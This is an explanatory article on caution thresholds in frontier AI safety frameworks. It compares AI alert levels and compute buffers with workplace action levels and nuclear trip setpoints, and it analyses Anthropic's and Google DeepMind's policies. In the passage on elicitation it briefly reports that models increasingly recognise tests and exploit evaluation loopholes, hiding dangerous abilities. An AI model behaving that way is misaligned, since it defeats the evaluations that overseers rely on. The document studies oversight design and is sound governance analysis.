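# Internal Caution Thresholds in Frontier AI Risk Management

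## What a caution threshold is

An internal caution threshold is a line that an AI developer sets in advance, below the point where it would treat a model as dangerous or where a legal limit applies. A model that reaches the line may be safe, but the developer has to respond by testing further, holding a review or adding safeguards. Workplace and nuclear safety rules contain similar lines, and AI companies began including them in published policies in 2023.

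### An invented example

Suppose a company worries that its next language model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so the company's biologists write 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. They judge that a model which answers 80% of them correctly could do much of what an expert adviser does, so the company sets 80% as the limit and promises not to release a model that reaches it without strong protections against misuse. The company also sets an alert score of 65%. When a model reaches that score, the head of testing must tell a committee of five named people within two days. The committee then has three weeks to order harder tests and decide whether engineers should start building the protections. A new model that scores 68% would trigger this review, but its training could continue.

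This example includes every part of a caution threshold. The company measures the share of questions answered correctly, though it could have chosen the computing power used in training or an estimate of deaths. It sets the threshold at 65%, and the 15 points between that level and the limit are the safety buffer. Test points are an awkward unit for a buffer because the company has to guess whether models will take two years to gain the last 15 or gain them in a single training run.

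The other parts of a caution threshold concern people. One is a required response with a deadline, without which nobody has to act when a model reaches the alert score. Another is a person responsible for deciding what the result means, because colleagues may argue that the test was too easy. The last is a person with the power to change the alert score. If the managers who want to release the model can raise it to 75% after seeing the result, the threshold doesn't constrain them.

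### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI companies put their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link test results to safeguards and decisions. The basic clause of a framework is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. Its main example is a model able to advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that determined users could not extract the advice and that terrorists could not steal the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, can strip out its training to refuse.

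If-then commitments appeal partly for a political reason. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who expect them never, because those who doubt the danger expect the "then" part to require little of them. The developer also doesn't have to wait for clear proof of the capability. It can leave a "buffer", as the Carnegie Endowment primer calls it, by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, which makes the if-then commitment a caution threshold. The primer acknowledges that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that the approach fits poorly with harms that build up through many small incidents.

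A few companies had frameworks by early 2024, but most of the others trace back to the AI Seoul Summit that May, where sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to monitor how close their models came to breaching them, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds.

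### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can easily calculate this number and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less computation than previously thought necessary. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

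A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which serious harm becomes plausible unless the developer adds safeguards. The 80% limit in the example is an attempt to quantify that level. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, without capability as a proxy. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

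In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that AI companies combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They argue that risk thresholds are better in principle because harm is what society cares about. A company can state the risks of cyberattack and biological attack in the same units and hold both to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds set by intuition may allow far more danger in one field than in another. Stating the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable.

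But nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, the worst events are rare, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company whose release depends on a low estimate also has a motive to produce one. So Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm, and uses it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. After that, it tests its models for that level of capability.

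To use made-up numbers for the biology example, the company will accept an added chance of one in 10,000 per year of a mass-casualty attack, and it believes that 20 people a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 200,000, and the biologists have to say what test score corresponds to that increase. If the true number of people is 200, the permitted increase is ten times smaller.

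A capability threshold derived from an unreliable risk model is unreliable too, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of threshold without dictating it. Deriving one still helps, because the company makes its guess once, in advance and in the open, and then bases its day-to-day decisions on something it can measure. Few companies have done even this, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

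### Why a lower line is needed

If a company knew exactly what its model could do, and could install protections overnight, the limit would be enough. Neither is the case.

Test scores are noisy. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about six points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the model's true level might be anywhere from 70% to 82%, a range that includes the 80% limit. When the interval overlaps the threshold, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a larger test. It also suggests that a developer may choose to compare the top of the interval, rather than the average, with the threshold. In this example, a model would then have to score below about 74% to count as under the limit, and this lower line would come from statistical uncertainty alone.

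Sampling error is at least something a statistician can size. Incomplete elicitation is harder. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with tools, better prompts or further training, and a model that fails a task in the company's tests may manage it when somebody else tries harder. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers to adapt, sets the bar at what a malicious actor with the full weights and code might attempt: training the model on the harmful task itself, connecting every useful tool, running several copies together. Testers with a few weeks before a launch will seldom exhaust those possibilities. The models make it harder still. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a dangerous ability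 could go undetected before release. It is safer to read a low score as a floor under the model's ability than as a measurement of it. (Errors in the other direction happen too, as when a model has memorised similar questions from its training data.)

Models also improve between tests. Under METR's template, the developer repeats its full evaluation when a model has had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and is a rough measure of capability. The six-month rule is there because refinements applied after training can also improve a model, and they account for an increasing share of progress. The buffer has to cover whatever a model might gain between tests, and the first company policies tried to calculate it on that basis.

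Safeguards also take time to build. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment primer described getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem with no guaranteed date of solution. Security strong enough to keep a capable state from stealing the weights can take long planning too. A company whose only threshold is the limit learns that it needs these safeguards when it reaches that limit. It must then stop work or break its promise, and it will be strongly tempted to reinterpret the limit instead.

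None of this determines how large the buffer should be. Raman and colleagues offer one of the few concrete suggestions, which is to set the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose weights the developer plans to publish and cannot later recall.

### Review, safeguards and halts

How low a company can set a threshold depends on the response it triggers. A review takes some staff time for more tests and a committee meeting, so a company can tolerate false alarms and set the threshold quite low. It will want better evidence before it installs a safeguard such as a filter on weapons advice, because the filter will also turn away some legitimate biologists. Halting release or training is the most disruptive response, and companies mostly reserve it for a model with a dangerous ability that their safeguards cannot contain. Raman and colleagues want small gains in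 a dangerous ability to trigger a closer look, because developers would have a reason not to look for gains if any detectable one counted as intolerable.

A review line also suits the tests that companies can practically run. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that most tests set tasks much easier than the dangerous one. For example, answering questions about biological weapons is much easier than guiding an amateur through a harmless project as difficult as making one. A model that does badly on one of these rule-out tests almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that does well might or might not have it. Karnofsky therefore proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could in practice run. If a model does well on those too, the developer has no practical way left to show that it lacks the ability, and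 should act as though it may well have it. Several companies reached a similar position in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company usually makes a separate judgement about whether to halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence common to its members' policies, in which the company assesses the model more closely and strengthens safeguards, then judges whether the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is low enough to release the model or train it further. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

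The METR template shows how one policy can combine these responses. METR wrote it for developers whose models are still well behind the leading ones.

| Line in METR's template | What the developer measures | Where the line sits | What reaching it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Capability Threshold | Scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming | Below the best models of early 2024 | Intensive testing for dangerous abilities |
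| Pre-Hazard Thresholds | Scores on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research | Well below human experts and the reference models | The same intensive testing |
| Hazardous Capability Thresholds | The dangerous abilities themselves | Left for the developer to define | Security and deployment safeguards matched to the ability |

A model has to stay under every score in the first two rows. If it reaches one, a named person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and the stricter regime starts at once. The safeguards in the last row apply unless the developer has reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the intensive tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts further frontier development until it can. A committee must approve any change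 to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes the change and a record of earlier versions.

METR's template leaves the threshold scores blank and gives only reference points, such as the 79% that human experts score on one test of laboratory protocols. Leading companies passed the general threshold, which is pegged to early 2024, long ago. The template's provision that a developer publish two sets of scores for each hazardous ability is more useful to them. The first set is the "early warning thresholds", below which the developer feels confident that a model lacks the ability. The second is its best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. Outsiders could then see the safety buffer between the two.

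## Action levels below legal limits in workplace and nuclear safety

Regulators of factories and nuclear plants used caution thresholds decades before AI companies did, and they had to work out how large the safety buffer should be. In American workplace rules, the threshold is the action level, which is often half the legal exposure limit. When workers' exposure reaches that level, their employer must start measuring exposure regularly and checking their health. The nearest equivalent in a reactor is the trip setpoint, the reading at which automatic equipment shuts the reactor down.

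### Benzene and noise

Benzene is an industrial solvent that can cause leukaemia. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Benzene* standard prohibits employers from exposing anyone to more than one part per million (1 ppm), averaged over an eight-hour shift, and sets an action level of 0.5 ppm. An employer who brings benzene into a workplace has 30 days to measure the air workers breathe. If the result is below 0.5 ppm, the employer can stop measuring until something changes, such as the process or the equipment.

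If the result is between 0.5 and 1 ppm, the employer must repeat the measurement and train the workers every year. Anyone who spends 30 or more days a year at that level gets a free yearly medical examination with a blood count. The employer doesn't have to reduce the exposure unless it is above 1 ppm. The employer must then improve the ventilation or other controls as far as is feasible, provide respirators in the meantime and measure every six months.

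For some workers, the action level serves as the exposure limit. If a worker's blood tests stay abnormal and the doctor refers them to a specialist, the employer must keep them out of areas where exposure may exceed the action level of 0.5 ppm, without cutting their pay.

The noise rule works in much the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational noise exposure* standard has a limit of 90 decibels over eight hours and an action level of 85. The permitted time doubles with every five-decibel drop, so it is 16 hours at 85 decibels, and an eight-hour shift at that level uses half the permitted dose. Someone who spends four hours at 90 decibels (permitted time 8 hours) and four at 80 (permitted time 32 hours) receives 4/8 + 4/32, or 62.5% of the dose, and is over the action level.

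The employer must then provide annual hearing tests, training and ear protectors, all free. Most workers can decline to wear the protectors at this level. If a test shows that a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at the frequencies the rule specifies, that worker must generally wear protectors, which must reduce the worker's exposure to 85 decibels.

Action levels are often, but not always, half the legal limit. In Columbia University's list of US standards for individual substances, the action level is half the limit for arsenic, cadmium and several others. For lead it is 30 micrograms per cubic metre against a limit of 50, for formaldehyde it is 0.5 ppm against a limit of 0.75, and asbestos has no action level.

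### Why half the limit?

The reasoning dates from the mid-1970s, when the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and its research counterpart, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), were drafting standards for about 400 substances. They didn't want every employer to monitor every worker indefinitely, so they needed a level below which measuring could stop. A short NIOSH technical report, *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability* (Leidel, Busch and Crouse, 1975), set out the case for half the legal limit.

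An employer might measure a worker's exposure on a single day and find it under the limit, but exposure on other days would still be unknown and could be much higher. Leidel and colleagues therefore wanted the employer to be 95% confident that a worker's exposure was over the limit on fewer than 5% of days.

They assumed that daily exposures follow a lognormal distribution, which means that exposures vary by multiplication and have a long tail of very bad days. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) describes the spread. With a GSD of 1.5, about two-thirds of days fall between the typical exposure divided by 1.5 and the typical exposure multiplied by 1.5. A GSD of 1 would mean that every day was the same. They also assumed that the sampling and laboratory work had a standard error of 10%. The formula is

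Z = [ln(x/S) + 1.645σ + ½ ln(1.01)] / √(σ² + ln(1.01))

where x is the one measurement, S is the limit and σ is the natural logarithm of the GSD. The 1.645 marks the point that only 5% of a normal distribution exceeds, and the 1.01 comes from the 10% measurement error (1 + 0.1²). A table of the normal distribution converts Z into the chance that at least 5% of the worker's days are over the limit.

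For a benzene worker with a reading of 0.5 ppm, half the limit, and a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, ln(0.5) is −0.693, σ is 0.405, and Z is about −0.05. This gives a 48% chance that the worker's exposure exceeds the limit on more than 5% of days. The chance is close to even because, if the measured day was typical, the worst 5% of days would start at 0.5 × 1.95, or about 0.97 ppm, just under the limit. Exposure on the measured day was as likely to be below the typical level as above it, and if it was even slightly below, more than 5% of days would exceed the limit.

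Leidel and colleagues gave these probabilities for a reading at half the limit. They appear to have read the values from a graph, so the values differ slightly from what the formula gives.

| Day-to-day GSD | Where the worst 5% of days start, as a multiple of a typical day | Chance that at least 5% of days are over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 47% |
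| 2.0 | 3.1 | 72% |
| 3.0 | 6.1 | 83% |

An action level of one half therefore meets the 5% target only if the GSD is about 1.22 or less, and the statisticians thought very few workplaces had so little variation. They had 105 estimates of the GSD for dusts and similar particles, with a median of about 1.65, and 59 for gases and vapours, with a median of about 1.55. These are a rough guide, since many of the gas estimates rested on three samples and most measured differences between workers or within a shift rather than between days. If a GSD of 1.5 is typical, the formula gives an action level of about a quarter of the limit. For a GSD of 2.0, Leidel and colleagues put it at 0.115 of the limit.

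They considered giving each worker a separate action level but rejected the idea because an employer would need many samples to estimate each person's variability. The choice of one half therefore looks more like a judgement about what employers could bear than a result of the formula. The calculation shows convincingly that a buffer is necessary, but also that the buffer they chose was too small for their own target.

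Eliminating measurement error in the benzene example would lower the 48% by less than one percentage point, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the days that nobody measured. The model also leaves out trends by assuming that the workplace stays the same. Leidel and colleagues warned that exposures could rise when a plant closes its doors for the winter or its ventilation deteriorates. Exposures therefore need to be measured again after a change in the workplace.

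Occupational hygienists have since moved on from these methods. In its 2022 guidance, *Testing Compliance with OELs for Airborne Substances*, the British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) calls NIOSH's 1977 manual on the subject pioneering but says that it and its successors soon went out of date because researchers learned more about how exposure behaves. According to BOHS, properly trained inspectors usually consider whether the employer really has the hazard under control, not only the numbers.

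### Trip setpoints in nuclear plants

A reactor can go wrong in seconds, so its caution thresholds trigger automatic devices rather than a committee review. In the United States, the *Technical specifications* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) requires safety limits on the important physical variables in a reactor, to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a variable passes its safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The rule also requires "limiting safety system settings" for automatic protective devices. The operator must choose each setting so that the device corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit.

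The calculation uses an intermediate value, the analytical limit, which is the point at which the plant's accident analysis assumes the protective action begins. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), written for a reactor the company was designing, explains that accident analyses don't normally allow for inaccurate instruments. Engineers have to make that allowance separately.

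To use invented numbers, suppose the safety limit for coolant pressure is 2,700 pounds per square inch (psi), and in the worst accident the pressure rises by 50 psi a second. The sensors, electronics and control rods together take two seconds to work, during which the pressure rises 100 psi. The analytical limit is therefore 2,600 psi, and the first 100 psi of the buffer allows for this response time.

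The rest of the buffer covers errors in the gauge, which has a range of 1,000 psi. The gauge may be wrong by 5 psi because of its basic accuracy and by 10 psi because of the temperature in the room. The manufacturer also quotes a drift of 0.25% of the range, or 2.5 psi, every six months. Technicians recalibrate the gauge every 24 months, so the engineers allow four times that drift, or 10 psi. These three errors are independent and will seldom all be at their worst together, so the engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15 psi.

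Suppose the gauge also consistently reads 5 psi low, and nobody can calibrate the error away. This bias is always in the same direction and can't cancel out, so the engineers add it in full. That brings the allowance to 20 psi, so they set the trip at 2,580 psi or lower.

The size of the allowance depends on convention as well as physics. According to the NRC's current guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), regulators and industry have debated whether to multiply a manufacturer's drift figure, as above, or to combine the six-month drifts by the square-root method. The second approach would halve the drift in the example to 5 psi and cut the total allowance to about 17 psi. The standard the NRC now endorses does require each random error term to cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Where data are too scarce for such an estimate, engineers must use a bounding value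 and document their reasons.

At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, for example, the turbine trip responds to falling oil pressure, so its setpoint is above the limit rather than below it. Duke Energy's *License Amendment Request to Modify Technical Specification 3.3.1* proposed a setpoint of 800 psi and an allowable value of 769 psi, which leaves 31 psi for instrument drift.

Nuclear plants learned from experience to leave a margin between setpoints and limits. ISA (2018), the International Society of Automation's standard for these settings, gives insufficient margin as the most common reason setpoints drifted out of compliance. Some operators had set the trip exactly at the limit. NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* recounts that operators filed so many reports of drifting instruments that the agency took up the matter as a generic safety issue. Operators filed these reports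 because the NRC had strict reporting rules. Without those rules, each plant might have treated its own drift as a minor maintenance problem.

Industry has also resisted larger buffers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, objected to a statement in the NRC's 2014 draft guide that a setpoint must leave only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. It wanted the NRC to endorse existing industry standards. The 2021 guide endorses an industry standard, but in a newer edition that contains the 95% requirement.

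US law limits a radiation worker's dose to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. The Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites and several large laboratories, uses an administrative control level of 2 rem a year, and individual sites often choose a lower level, such as 0.5 rem. Exceeding an administrative level is legal but requires approval from a senior manager or official. Dose adds up over the year, so a supervisor can see a worker approaching the level and assign the next job to someone else.

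### How far the analogy with AI holds

Action levels work because the people who use them can measure the hazard and know roughly how wrong the measurement may be. Someone else sets the legal limit, and everyone knows in advance what must happen when the action level is reached. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

The most obvious difference is in what is measured. Benzene in the air harms workers directly, whereas a model's score on a biology test is a proxy for what it might help somebody do. Training compute, the unit used for buffers in the first company policies, is an even weaker proxy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy drawn from nuclear and aviation practice. A developer would ask a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting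 malware into a large company by, say, ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form the test. The score would have an agreed meaning, but it would be only as reliable as the experts' guesses.

Errors are harder to handle in AI testing. NIOSH had 164 estimates of how much exposure varies, but nobody has a comparable record of how far AI tests fall short of a model's real ability. Weak elicitation is a bias in the nuclear engineering sense, because it makes the reading too low every time. A larger test reduces random error but not this bias. The nuclear practice of adding a bias in full, and using a documented bounding value where data are missing, seems right to copy, but it could produce a buffer so large that every new model falls inside it.

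AI capability also rises over time, whereas the NIOSH model assumed no trend. The response-time part of the reactor calculation is therefore a better guide. A company would multiply the rate at which models improve by the time it needs to build safeguards. However, AI companies have no upper limit on how much the next training run could improve a model, as engineers do on how fast pressure rises in the worst reactor accident.

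Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should, in principle, set the limit through a democratic process, as in aviation. AI developers instead choose their own level of risk, mostly without stating it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries and finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in all four. The NRC, for example, expects operators to keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Regulators don't have to start with a number, though. British nuclear operators mainly have to show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Outside review is a more consistent feature of these systems than a numerical limit.

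Behrens and Özcan concede that no other industry shares all of AI's key features, but they argue that several partly similar industries can still offer good practices. Koessler and colleagues raise fair doubts about estimates of AI risk, but these apply mainly to calculating the size of a buffer. A company can copy the duty to report and the fixed response without knowing any probabilities.

AI companies come closest to workplace and nuclear safety in having a fixed response to a crossed threshold, since they can write one down at any time. Campos and colleagues propose pairing every risk threshold with a required level of protection, and pausing development if the developer can't reach that level. Behrens and Özcan found that the policies companies had adopted were vague about both the conditions for acting and the actions that might follow. The EU and some American states have begun to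 attach legal duties to such policies, but companies still usually set their own thresholds and can change them. A nuclear operator can get permission to change its setpoints without a new licence amendment each time, but it must calculate them by a method the NRC has already reviewed.

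## Compute buffers in the first AI company policies

The first safety frameworks from Anthropic (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) both set a numerical safety buffer, measured in effective compute. Anthropic chose 6x, so that its tests would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped the figure, saying that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence.

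### Testing every 4x, with a 6x buffer

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training a level 3 model. But serious tests take a long time, so a model could reach level 3 during training before anybody noticed.

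The company therefore committed to testing after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them with about 6x less effective compute than it would need to reach the level of concern.

Suppose that models become dangerous at 60 invented units of effective compute, so the tests should trip at 10. A model at 9.9 units passes. The next compute-based test comes at 39.6 units, and the model trips it when its effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue during testing.

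If a model reached the threshold on a test and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. If the model really was close to level 3, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed level 3, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

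Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It called capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and promised "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model before it reached one. These evaluations were the forerunner of the company's later alert thresholds. Google was "aiming" to test after every 6x increase in effective compute, which it put at very roughly a doubling of model size or slightly more, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer was the same size as the testing interval, so a model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no margin for running the tests. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests.

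### How long the buffer lasts

Engineers need time to build safeguards, so the important measure of a 6x buffer is how many months it lasts. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of *B* lasts 12 × ln *B* / ln *g* months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses growth of 9x a year as an example of normal progress and 81x a year as an example of progress at double the pace. At 9x a year, a 6x buffer lasts about 9.8 months (12 × ln 6 / ln 9). At 81x, it lasts about 4.9 months.

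Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. The next test is three months away, testing takes one month, and building the safeguards takes four. At 9x a year, the company finishes with 1.8 months to spare. At 81x, the buffer runs out 3.1 months before the safeguards are ready, and the company must stop training for that long or break its promise.

In general, a company can avoid a pause only if

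*I* + *E* + *S* ≤ 12 ln *B* / ln *g*

where *I* is the interval between tests, *E* is the time needed to run them and *S* is the time needed to build safeguards, all in months. Equivalently, the buffer has to be at least *g*<sup>(*I*+*E*+*S*)/12</sup>. For the eight months in the illustration, that is 4.3x at the slower growth rate and 19x at the faster one.

A company that is willing to pause training can leave *S* out of its buffer, because it can build the safeguards during the pause. Anthropic assumed this when it set its buffer, which had to cover the time between tests and the time spent testing. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It is uncertain whether a company would accept three months without training while its competitors continued.

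Growth is also smooth in the formula, but companies train models in separate runs, and one run may be many times larger than the last. Anthropic therefore committed to testing models during training runs. A half-trained model has not yet had all the fine-tuning that makes it useful, so the tests may underestimate its underlying ability. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning for the tests and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining error.

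### From compute to a test score

The testers also had to convert 6x into a score. In principle, they could test models of several sizes and plot the scores against effective compute. Suppose a hypothetical biology test has a limit of 80%. If scores rise eight points with every doubling of effective compute, a 6x increase (about 2.6 doublings) adds about 21 points, so the alert belongs at 59%. If scores rise only four points per doubling, it belongs at about 70%. Both figures depend on the trend continuing up to a level that no model has yet reached.

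Anthropic never managed this conversion in every field of risk. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff could not confidently predict a buffer with their techniques, so they had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while model abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need proper predictions later.

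A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post from October 2024, pointed out a simpler problem with the tests for autonomy, which was that the company used only five tasks as its early warning. If those tasks were typical of the ones that defined the danger level, a model could be over the 50% line and still pass only two of the five. Indeed, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would pass two or fewer about half the time. The commenter allowed that Anthropic might have compensated by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which would make the warning easier to trigger. Even so, nobody could have said whether the distance between that warning and the danger level was 6x or 2x.

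### What compute leaves out

Effective compute is an estimate. In 2023 Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. If a new model trained with 10 units of computation performs as well as a model trained with 30 units using older techniques, its effective compute is 30. The company proposed estimating this from measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The EU's AI Act uses raw computation, which does not require this kind of estimate.

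The bigger problem is that much of a model's improvement comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning can teach it to follow instructions or use a web browser at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Programmers can also put the model inside software that lets it run code, read the errors and try again.

Users can also apply more computation when running the model, for example by generating several attempts and keeping the best, a method called best-of-N. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. A user who can recognise the right answer therefore gains a lot without any change in the model's training compute.

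The first policy partly allowed for this. A model counted as level 3 if anyone could bring it to that level with extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what an attacker could do with $1 million. But this rule concerned how thoroughly to test a model, and the 4x rule still helped decide when to test it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, outperformed the company's previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, without reaching the 4x threshold for the full set of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it solved 64% of the problems on an internal test of fixing bugs and adding features to software, against 38% for Opus. A 26-point gain on a programming test doesn't show that a model has become dangerous, and Anthropic ran other safety tests before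 release. But a similar gain on the hypothetical biology test would use up the whole 21-point buffer without triggering the 4x rule, leaving only the three-month rule to catch it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) later estimated in a footnote that computing power for leading models grew 4.2x a year between 2018 and 2024. It put the yearly gains from better algorithms at 2.8x and, informally, those from improvements after training at 3x. Multiplied together, these give about 35x a year, and at that rate a 6x buffer lasts six months. Counting only computing power and algorithms would give an estimate of almost nine months.

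### The October 2024 revision

The second version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the 4x rule, doubled the time limit to six months and dropped the 6x buffer.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4x | 6x, as an aim | 4x |
| Time between tests | 3 months | 3 months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | 6 months of fine-tuning and other improvements |
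| Safety buffer | 6x, as an aim | 6x or 3 months of fine-tuning | No figure |

Instead of using the buffer, staff would informally forecast how much a model's results might improve before the next full round of tests, then write a report arguing that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the argument was good enough and share their decision with the board before going ahead. If the company couldn't make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

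Anthropic's reasons were mostly practical. It had found that testing every three months led teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or be triggered too early. As for the 6x figure, Anthropic judged that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be.

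The company also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and said the extra time had led to better testing. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic considered the risk from all these lapses minimal.

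The three days hardly matter, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a buffer can't provide its intended margin if weak testing has already used up part of it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed the company's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and noted that Anthropic had said in an earlier report that it expected to have missed much of a model's ability. An Anthropic employee replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have shown it crossing them. The post had already conceded that last point.

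The critic called the new testing schedule weaker but thought six months "fine for now", and expected that to change as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. The critic also found a loophole, which was that Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due without saying how often. If it checked every two months, one check could fall at five and a half months, before the tests were due, and the next at seven and a half. The employee read the policy as promising full tests at least every six months. The critic agreed that this was surely the intention, but objected that outsiders could no longer state exactly what Anthropic had committed to.

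Anthropic's own estimate that effective compute grows 35x a year makes a six-month gap between tests look riskier. At that rate, effective compute grows 5.9x in six months, which would have used up almost all of the old buffer before the next tests began. The new policy gave testers about another month to finish, by which time the growth would be 8x. The 4x rule wouldn't necessarily have triggered a test sooner, since it didn't count improvements made after pretraining. These figures may overstate the problem, because the post's author suspected that the estimate of 3x a year for those improvements was too high. Without them, growth over seven months is only 4.2x.

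Critics objected more strongly to the loss of fixed numbers. The post complained that the procedure for deciding whether a model was safe enough amounted to little more than the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and called for strong outside auditing. One commenter passed on a claim from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one.

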